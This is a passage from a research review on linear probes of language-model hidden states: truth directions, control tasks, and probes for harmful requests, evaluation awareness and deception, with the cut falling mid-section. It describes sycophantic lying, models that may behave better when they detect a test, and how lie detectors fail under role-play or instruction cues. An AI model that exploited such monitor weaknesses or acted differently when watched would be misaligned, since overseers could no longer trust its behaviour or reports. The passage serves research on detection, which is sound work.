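Marks and Tegmark argued that large enough models have a shared truth direction. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Model size seemed to matter, since true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

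Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found that at layer 12 of Llama 2-13B, the truth direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for their negations. They suggest that truth gets mixed up with a second property, such as how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China".

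Suppose a model's hidden states each contain two numbers. The first tracks truth and the second tracks association, which is twice as strong. True plain statements average (1, 2) and false ones (−1, −2), while true negated statements average (1, −2) and false ones (−1, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements points along (1, 2), so it gives true negated statements an average score of −3 and false ones 3, which is backwards. Training on both kinds cancels out the association, so the probe uses only the first number, which works for both. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements.

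In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a similar fix that uses two directions. One separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they are negated. The other scores true statements higher than false ones when they are plain but lower when they are negated, like the second number in the example.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between these two directions depends on the layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing.

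Their probes show that results from a single layer can be misleading. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it worked well on both kinds only in the middle layers.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure of truth probes to transfer across wordings to the models rather than to the probes. They trained four types of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2-7B, on four in Llama 2-13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. In the more capable models, the type of probe hardly mattered.

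However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, even though a probe that meets this threshold could be wrong nearly half the time. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A later layer might have transferred better, so some of the apparent difference between models may come from the choice of layer.

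### Different tasks and instructions

Bao and colleagues also tested their probes, which were trained only on simple statements, on answers to trivia questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. Most of the answers it rejected were therefore wrong, but it still accepted about 65% of all the wrong answers.

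Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven question sets on subjects such as trivia, biology and school mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes transferred well between general-knowledge sets but usually failed between those sets and the ones on biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even lower similarities in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across three question sets, most were below 0.17 and none was above 0.31.

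"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for some of these pairs. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden states would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The transfer tests are better evidence. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the question sets and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh set. A more complex probe that could route different inputs to different small networks did no better.

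Predicting whether an answer is correct is also a different task from telling true statements from false ones. A probe trained to predict correctness may partly detect how difficult a question is, and the model may represent a hard calculation differently from an obscure trivia question. If so, the probe's failure to transfer from one kind of question to another would be weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

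Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements and still found that transfer depended on the task. They trained one probe on statements that counted cities in a list of two, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUC on lists of five cities was only 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. Yet at layer 25 the probe for one-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, so it transferred better to geography than to harder arithmetic. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the decline.

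In the same study, when the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the probe's direction was almost orthogonal to the one for the bare statement. The wording of the instruction made much less difference, since the directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. Jayabahu's single probe for the secret bit also worked under all 14 variants of the game's instructions.

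The alignment may occur partly because the researchers read the model's state just before it answers. The probes may partly detect the coming "yes" or "no", whatever the instruction's wording. This could help predict the answer but would be weaker evidence of a stable representation of truth.

### Directions that are shared and directions that are not

To reconcile these findings, Ying and colleagues propose that a model has some directions that separate true from false in many domains, some that work in a few, and others that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain may find a mixture of these directions.

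Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: whether an action is wrong, by common judgement.

They added two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each one with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Their honest examples were cases where the expert favoured the model's original answer.

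In the other kind, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so true statements are labeled as lies. A probe that detected only literal truth would rank these lies as more honest than the false statements.

Every probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data, but their AUC was only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. One probe trained on all the domains together performed about as well on each as the best individual probe.

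A probe can fail to transfer even when a common direction exists. Many directions can separate the examples in a narrow training set, and the training procedure doesn't favor one that also works on other data. In the negation example, the probe trained on plain statements failed completely on negated ones, although the first number separated both kinds perfectly. A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token, as the persona tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* showed.

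The success of joint training is harder to interpret, because a probe that adds unrelated directions together can work on all of its training data. The joint probe in case B of the toy model did this, even though truth was encoded in a different number for each wording.

Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a single probe trained on all seven of their question sets did almost as well as seven separate probes. So did a probe made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. They took this as evidence that the seven directions were nearly independent, since overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. Ying and colleagues took the success of their own joint probe as evidence of a general direction. These interpretations can both be correct, because a direction can work across datasets without corresponding to a single feature that the model uses.

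Transfer to domains outside the training data is better evidence of a shared truth direction. That evidence is strong for the five kinds of truth and weak for sycophantic lies. The joint probe also can't be detecting literal truth alone, because to succeed on both the expectation-inverted set and ordinary statements, it must give true statements lower scores in one setting and higher scores in the other.

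Training a model to act as an assistant seems to widen the gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the assistant version. The two Qwen models tested showed a similar change only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

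### A better measure of similarity between probes

Ordinary cosine similarity treats all the numbers in a hidden state as equally important. Most of the variation in Llama's hidden states, however, lies in a small fraction of their 8,192 dimensions. Two probes may differ greatly in dimensions that hardly vary and still rank nearly every statement the same way. Ying and colleagues correct for this with a covariance-weighted cosine, also known as the Mahalanobis cosine:

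weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the first number accounts for most of the variation in each probe's score.

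Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For example, the ordinary cosine between the directions for definitional and empirical truth was close to zero, but the definitional probe had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

The strong relationship is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect on it, so any probe whose scores closely match its scores will also do well. The measure helps explain transfer, but it can't predict transfer to a domain without labelled examples, because researchers need them to train the second probe.

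It also weakens one part of the case against a shared truth direction. Azizian and colleagues and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* both call directions nearly orthogonal based on ordinary cosines, which can be low even when transfer is good. This doesn't affect the failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

### Removing directions one by one

To find directions that differ in how generally they apply, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from every hidden state, and trained another probe on what remained. They removed the direction with the same formula that Acevedo and colleagues applied to the translation average.

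The first five directions they found this way each worked well across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The researchers then removed directions shared by only some of the domains and trained separate probes on what was left. Most of these probes still classified their own domain accurately but were close to chance on the others.

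The final probes transferred poorly partly because the method had already removed the directions that transfer across domains. But the method didn't guarantee that the probes would be accurate within their own domains. Their accuracy there shows that the model also represents each kind of truth in ways that the other kinds don't share.

A second test found directions between these extremes. Ying and colleagues removed all the information that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then retrained the probes for the other kinds. The retrained probes were still perfect on their own domains. They also still transferred to some other domains, but failed completely on the rest.

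The general direction was worse for steering than most of the specific ones. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

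These effects are small and come from one model. The test questions were factual, which favoured the specific directions because many of them came from datasets of factual statements. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, which may explain why it did harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. If so, a general direction could help detect falsehoods even though it works poorly for correcting them.

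### A direction created by fine-tuning

Vahideh Zolfaghari's *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* reports an honesty direction that separated "honest" from "dishonest" examples almost perfectly on the original questions but performed close to chance on paraphrases. This is weak evidence about ordinary truth probes, because the two kinds of examples came from different versions of each model, one fine-tuned on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. The probe was trained to tell the two versions' hidden states apart, so it could use any consistent difference between them, including differences unrelated to honesty.

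Fine-tuning alone creates differences of this kind. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random sets of data, with no difference in honesty between them. A probe could still tell the two versions apart almost perfectly from the first layer. The difference it detected had little overlap with the honesty direction by ordinary cosine similarity, but removing it made the honesty probe's predictions somewhat less reliable. Before any fine-tuning, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.84.

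The paraphrase result is also hard to reconcile with another test in the same study. In four of the five kinds of model, the honesty direction had an AUC above 0.99 on MMLU questions, which differ from the original questions in both wording and subject. If the direction were tied to the original phrasing, it should have failed on these questions too.

Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, so the paraphrase test may have used models fine-tuned with different settings, which could explain the discrepancy. It could also explain why replacing a few words lowered the AUC as much as translating the whole question into another language and back. Testing the original questions on those models would show whether paraphrasing caused the drop.

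### Reversals within a conversation

A probe can also stop working partway through a conversation, even when the question and the possible answers stay exactly the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions, supplied both possible answers, and recorded the hidden state at each "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones and measured a margin:

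margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer)

If the factual answer to one question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. A negative total means the probe generally scores the factual answer lower than the other one.

In a first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, the margin became negative. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which was always the factual one in the probe's training data. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that its direction had to work for both.

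Even this probe reversed on some questions in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one conversation about the model's consciousness and another in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers also changed, as the table shows.

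| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The researchers asked each topic's questions only after the conversation on that topic, so the table has no accuracy figures for the other combinations. The factual answers about consciousness are also open to dispute, since they assume the model has no conscious experience. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

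They think the reversals reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in its knowledge. When they replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. After the chakras conversation, asking the model to review its replies critically moved the margin partway back. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model also showed reversals, but the 4-billion-parameter model changed little.

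The model still represents the two answers differently, as with Jayabahu's reversed probes. But reversing every score would misrank general facts, which kept their original ranking in the same conversation. For the same reason, checking the probe on general facts partway through would not reveal the problem.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found that, with no earlier conversation, steering Gemma along one direction in its internal state just before the answer made it more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

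## Telling meaning from surface cues in a probe's reading

A probe that fails on new text may never have detected the property it was meant to find. Suppose the harmful requests in a dataset are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions. A probe can separate them by grammar alone, and it will score just as well on held-out examples from the same dataset, because those differ in grammar too. It can therefore be highly accurate on such a test without having learned anything about harm. Researchers use several controls to find out what a probe responds to, but each tests for something narrower than its name suggests.

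### Control tasks and their limits

The best-known control tests whether a probe could simply have memorised its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. They used hidden states from ELMo, a language model older than those in the rest of this research. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No rule of English explains such labels, and a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then calculated:

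selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Although it matched the linear probe on the real tags, it could have done so largely by memorising. Shrinking its inner layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

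However, a high score on the control task isn't always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked less selective than competing methods, although another test in the paper supported the opposite conclusion. The random tags depend on which word is present, and hidden states contain that information, so the control partly measures the states as well as the probe.

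Control tasks rely on a distinction between learning a task and reading a representation, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label. On that definition, the two are the same, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model's states never contain more information about the label than the sentence did, because computation can't add information. A successful probe can show at most that the model has made the information easier to extract, and mutual information doesn't measure how easy extraction is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tries to measure this by counting the bits needed to transmit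 the labels to someone who already has the states. Labels that a probe has to memorise take more bits, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

Pimentel and colleagues also offer a replacement for the control task. They compare the state R with a stripped-down version, c(R), that keeps only the identity of the word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here T is the label and I is mutual information. Suppose "love" is a noun in half of its uses and a verb in the other half. Knowing only the word leaves one bit of uncertainty about its part of speech, so if the model's state determines which it is, the gain is one bit. For a word that is always a noun, the gain is zero. With states from BERT, another early model, the estimated gain for part-of-speech tagging was positive in only five of eleven languages. Most of what the probes appeared to find was available from the words alone.

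A larger limitation of control tasks is that a probe can pass them by reading surface form rather than meaning. The probe that detects commands instead of harm would do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it detects the wrong property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. That inference fails whenever the training labels coincide with a simple cue, because a linear probe can learn the cue without memorising anything.

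A control that targets a particular cue is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' performance, but other cues still could.

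### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such targeted tests on probes trained to detect harmful requests. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out requests from the training datasets. On two collections of harmful requests from outside the training data, they detected between 0% and 43.4%.

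A badly placed cut-off doesn't seem to be the main problem here, although it could produce numbers like these even if the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. With one of the two training sets, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of harmless requests from a new dataset than of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless requests and 0% of the harmful ones.

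Wang and colleagues next tested a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the words of the input and no hidden states. Theirs was naive Bayes, which counts words and short sequences of words. Its accuracy on the original datasets ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was usually above 0.95. Since word counts were nearly enough to classify the inputs, the probes' 98% accuracy was not evidence that they detected anything deeper than word choice, though this doesn't prove that they relied on vocabulary.

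In the most direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the harmful requests to make their content harmless while keeping their grammar and length the same. Probes for three of the models still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions into a different form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words. They evidently responded to a style of instruction and to trigger words. Paraphrasing the harmful requests in the same way would complete the case, since a probe for harm should still flag those.

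Wang and colleagues' experiments don't justify their doubt that models' internal states represent harmfulness robustly. As with Jayabahu's secret bit, training data in which two properties coincide can't determine which one a probe learns, so these probes may have learned form even if the states represent harm well. Only training a probe on different data can distinguish these possibilities.

### Tests that don't look like tests

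Viliana Devbunova ran that comparison for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers care about this ability because a model that has it might behave better when tested. Earlier studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages and took the probes' success as evidence that models have this ability. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with four lettered options, so the probes could have been detecting the layout.

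*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crossed the two factors using two new sets. One contained users' messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The other contained opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual chat. The table shows the share of each set that a probe on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as a test.

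| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual lines from a benchmark | Users' messages | Users' messages in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against users' messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's readings tracked layout almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets. Tone can't either, because rewriting users' messages in an academic style without changing their layout had practically no effect. The second row shows the result of decorrelated training, in which each format appears with both labels, so format no longer predicts the label and the probe has to rely on something else. The negated statements that Marks and Tegmark added to their training data worked the same way.

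It is less clear what the second probe detects. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources, and the source still determines the label, so a probe could succeed by recognising the dialogue benchmark or the style of the model that did the rewriting. There is also reason to doubt that the probe detects testing in general, because the opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to show that it came from a test, and neither probe classified any prompt from two safety benchmarks as a test, although those prompts exist only for testing. Training on all four sets removed the dependence on layout, but showing that a general sense of being tested replaced it would require benchmarks from outside the training data.

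*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reused Devbunova's prompts to examine what models say when asked whether a prompt comes from a test. The models' answers also depended heavily on format. The best AUC among 32 runs was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's AUC fell to 0.508, from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts.

Their probes held up much better when the questions were reworded. On a set of 400 questions, rewording reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, yet a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on every reworded version. This qualifies Devbunova's result without overturning it, because rewording a question is a milder change than moving it into a benchmark layout and may have left intact whatever cue the probe used. The AUC also depends on the probing method, since difference-of-means probes on the same question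 set reached at most 0.86.

### Instructions to deceive

The usual way of training deception probes lets them learn surface cues instead of deception. The researcher instructs a model to be honest, then to be dishonest, and supplies the same factual statement as its reply each time. The probe learns to distinguish the two conditions from the model's internal states over the reply. Because the statement is identical, the probe can't rely on its content, but it can rely on any other difference the instructions leave in those states, including traces of the instructions' wording.

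Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the layer, the set of facts and the tokens the probe reads. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance on deception benchmarks, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

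Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, since changing the intention mattered far more than changing the topic. Their test of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, gives this interpretation some support. They wrote instruction pairs for each kind and tested the resulting probes on artificial examples of each. The matching probe was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, while about three would be expected by chance.

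But the 70.6% alone doesn't show that the probes track intent rather than wording. Two instructions that describe different lies also use different words, and either difference could affect the probe. The share also depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers. A cleaner test would be to write several paraphrases of every instruction pair and compare the variance within a kind of deception with the variance between kinds. If paraphrases of "tell an overt lie" gave widely scattered results, the probes would be tracking wording. The standard probe's errors suggest that it detects something broader than an intention to deceive. It flagged many harmless passages of fiction, and on one benchmark of lies told under pressure its AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

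*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examines how probes perform when the instruction no longer predicts the label. The researchers had three models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a character's false answer as a lie because the model gives the true answer when it isn't playing a role. In the simplest version of the test, most of the earlier probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in this version, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can separate them just by recognising the prompt.

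They then placed both answers after the same character prompt. The score of a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, similar to the standard probe Natarajan and colleagues used, fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of another, which reads the model's state as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Some probes' scores barely changed. For example, a probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to identical prompts went from 0.906 to 0.901.

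To find out what the failing probes had learned, the team built three datasets in which the truth goes against a suspected cue:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief but has no instruction to voice it.
- Compliance: the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction, such as a request for square brackets, and the wrong answer obeys it.

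Compliance lowered the probes' scores the most. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception had ranked truths and lies backwards on other tests. The probe that had performed best on the shared prompts scored only 0.032. Most of these probes apparently responded to whether the model was following its instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data.

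The team trained a new probe on simple facts and on cases in which the prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the shared character prompts and 1.000 on all three cue tests. The researchers note that the perfect scores mean little because they chose the training data to remove those cues. The character result is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. Still, they can only remove cues they have thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three cue tests but scored 0.171 on the shared prompts, so some unidentified cue must have misled it.

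### Probes that beat the words

Not every probe fails under these controls. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect what a request requires of an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. To test whether the probes relied on surface cues, they collected 220 queries with misleading wording. One query gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests that the agent needs to check a live database, but the query already contains the answer.

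The table shows how often each classifier got all three requirements right for Llama 3.1 8B. The bag-of-words classifier counts words and word pairs, the n-gram classifier also counts short runs of letters, and E5 is a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector.

| Classifier | Ordinary queries (920) | Misleading queries (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
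| N-grams | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.13% | 37.27% |

Probes on three other models scored between 58.18% and 62.27% on the misleading queries. The probes therefore use something these baselines miss, but they lose about a third of their accuracy, so misleading words affect them too.

The probe's advantage over the word-based classifiers is uneven across the three requirements. On queries designed to mislead about the need for outside information, the Llama probe was right on 56 of 77 and the n-gram classifier on 50, a gap that could easily be chance. The probe did best at detecting the need to change something in the world, with 97% against 79% for the bag of words. But Choo and colleagues label that requirement by the explicit verb in the query, so "find a hotel" never counts as a booking. The probe's success there may reflect detection of the relevant verb more than any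 inference about what the user needs. The clearest sign that the probe detects more than vocabulary comes from the need for calculation, where it scored 67% and the best baseline 56%.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) applied a wider range of controls. Its probes identify eight kinds of step in a model's written reasoning, including recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. On Qwen3-8B, the probes' average AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier based on word counts and 0.718 for one given only the step's position. On Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 0.899, 0.802 and 0.751. Word counts alone therefore achieve about four-fifths of the probes' improvement over guessing on Qwen3-8B.

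Jeong and colleagues ran further tests on the remaining fifth. On steps containing words typical of a different kind of step, the Qwen3-8B probe still had an AUC of 0.919. They also tracked common tokens that occur in two kinds of step. In the early layers, a token's states from the two kinds were mixed together, but by the middle and later layers they had separated. Since the token is the same, the difference must come from its context.

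These results are good evidence that the probes detect more than vocabulary, but not that the states contain information absent from the text. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the written reasoning, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 steps. A text-only classifier as capable as GPT-5 would match the labels perfectly. Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline is therefore only as strong a test as the baseline's ability to extract information from the text, which is a practical consequence of Pimentel and colleagues' point about the sentence.

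### When isolating the property doesn't help

Another way to remove shortcuts is to train the probe on pairs of examples that differ only in the property it should detect. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this for code correctness. Their original pairs matched a benchmark's reference solution with a language model's failed attempt at the same problem, so the two programs could also differ in variable names, structure and algorithm. For the controlled pairs, they introduced one small fault into the reference solution, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and kept the result only if it failed the benchmark's tests.

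Averaged over four models, probes trained on the controlled pairs separated new pairs of this kind 83.3% of the time on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that use external libraries. But they picked the correct program from four candidates only 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Probes trained on the original, messier pairs picked correctly 56.7% of the time. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, a set of simpler problems, where probes trained on the controlled pairs scored 47.6% and those trained on the original pairs scored 52.8%.

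Part of the gap on BigCodeBench comes from the choice of layer. The layer that best separates the controlled pairs works poorly for ranking candidates, and choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own data instead raised the controlled probes' score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even with the best possible layer, the controlled probes reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the other probes. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging independent attempts. The artificial faults in the damaged copies may also differ from the mistakes models make.

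The original probes may have succeeded partly by recognising who wrote each program. In their training pairs, the correct program is a reference solution and the faulty one was written by a model. If the four candidates differ in the same way, some of the 56.7% may come from this shortcut, which the controlled pairs removed. But when Ribeiro and colleagues added faulty programs that a language model had rewritten, which should bring back part of the difference in authorship, accuracy stayed at 19.0%. Authorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Testing the probes on correct and faulty programs by the same model would settle the question.

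### What each control can establish

The table separates what each control shows about the probe from what it shows about the model.

| Control | Conclusion about the probe | Conclusion about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | A high score means it could have memorised its training data. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut. | Almost none |
| Text-only baseline | If the baseline does as well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it reads more than words. If the probe wins, it uses something the baseline misses. | A win means the states make some information easier to extract than that baseline can. |
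| New form, same property | Failure means it depends on the old form. | Failure leaves open whether the states represent the property. |
| Pairs that differ only in the property | Success means it detects that difference, which may be narrower than the property of interest. | Success means the states register the difference. |
| Decorrelated training | Success on new sources means it doesn't need the cue that the researchers removed. | The states contain information about the label apart from that cue. |

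None of the five shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Showing that requires an intervention. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. Steering towards "test" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering the other way made it less likely. The shifts were as large as 7.5 percentage points, and random directions had no such effect. But the researchers computed the direction from contrasting prompts, so it may reflect both whether the model is being tested and whether the prompt looks like a test.

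## How an irrelevant word, symbol or format reaches the answer

Rewording a prompt always changes some of the model's hidden states, but usually not the answer. To explain why the answer sometimes does change, researchers have to find out which hidden-state changes affect it and which parts of the model carry them to the output.

### An upper bound on the change

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start with calculus. Let h₀ be the hidden state that one prompt produces at some layer, and h₁ the state that an equivalent prompt produces there. The remaining layers turn this state into a log-probability for the correct answer. If h₀ and h₁ are close enough, the log-probability changes almost in a straight line between them:

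change in log-probability ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, a vector that records how fast the log-probability rises or falls as each number in the state changes. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. Since a cosine is never above 1 or below −1, the size of the change has an approximate upper bound:

size of change ≤ length of g × length of (h₁ − h₀)

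Suppose the displacement has a length of 70 and the gradient has a length of 0.05. The bound then allows a change of 3.5 nats (natural-log units), which would multiply or divide the probability of the answer by 33. But if the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.02, as would be typical of two random directions in a hidden state, the change is 0.07 nats, or about 7%.

### Whether models push paraphrases apart

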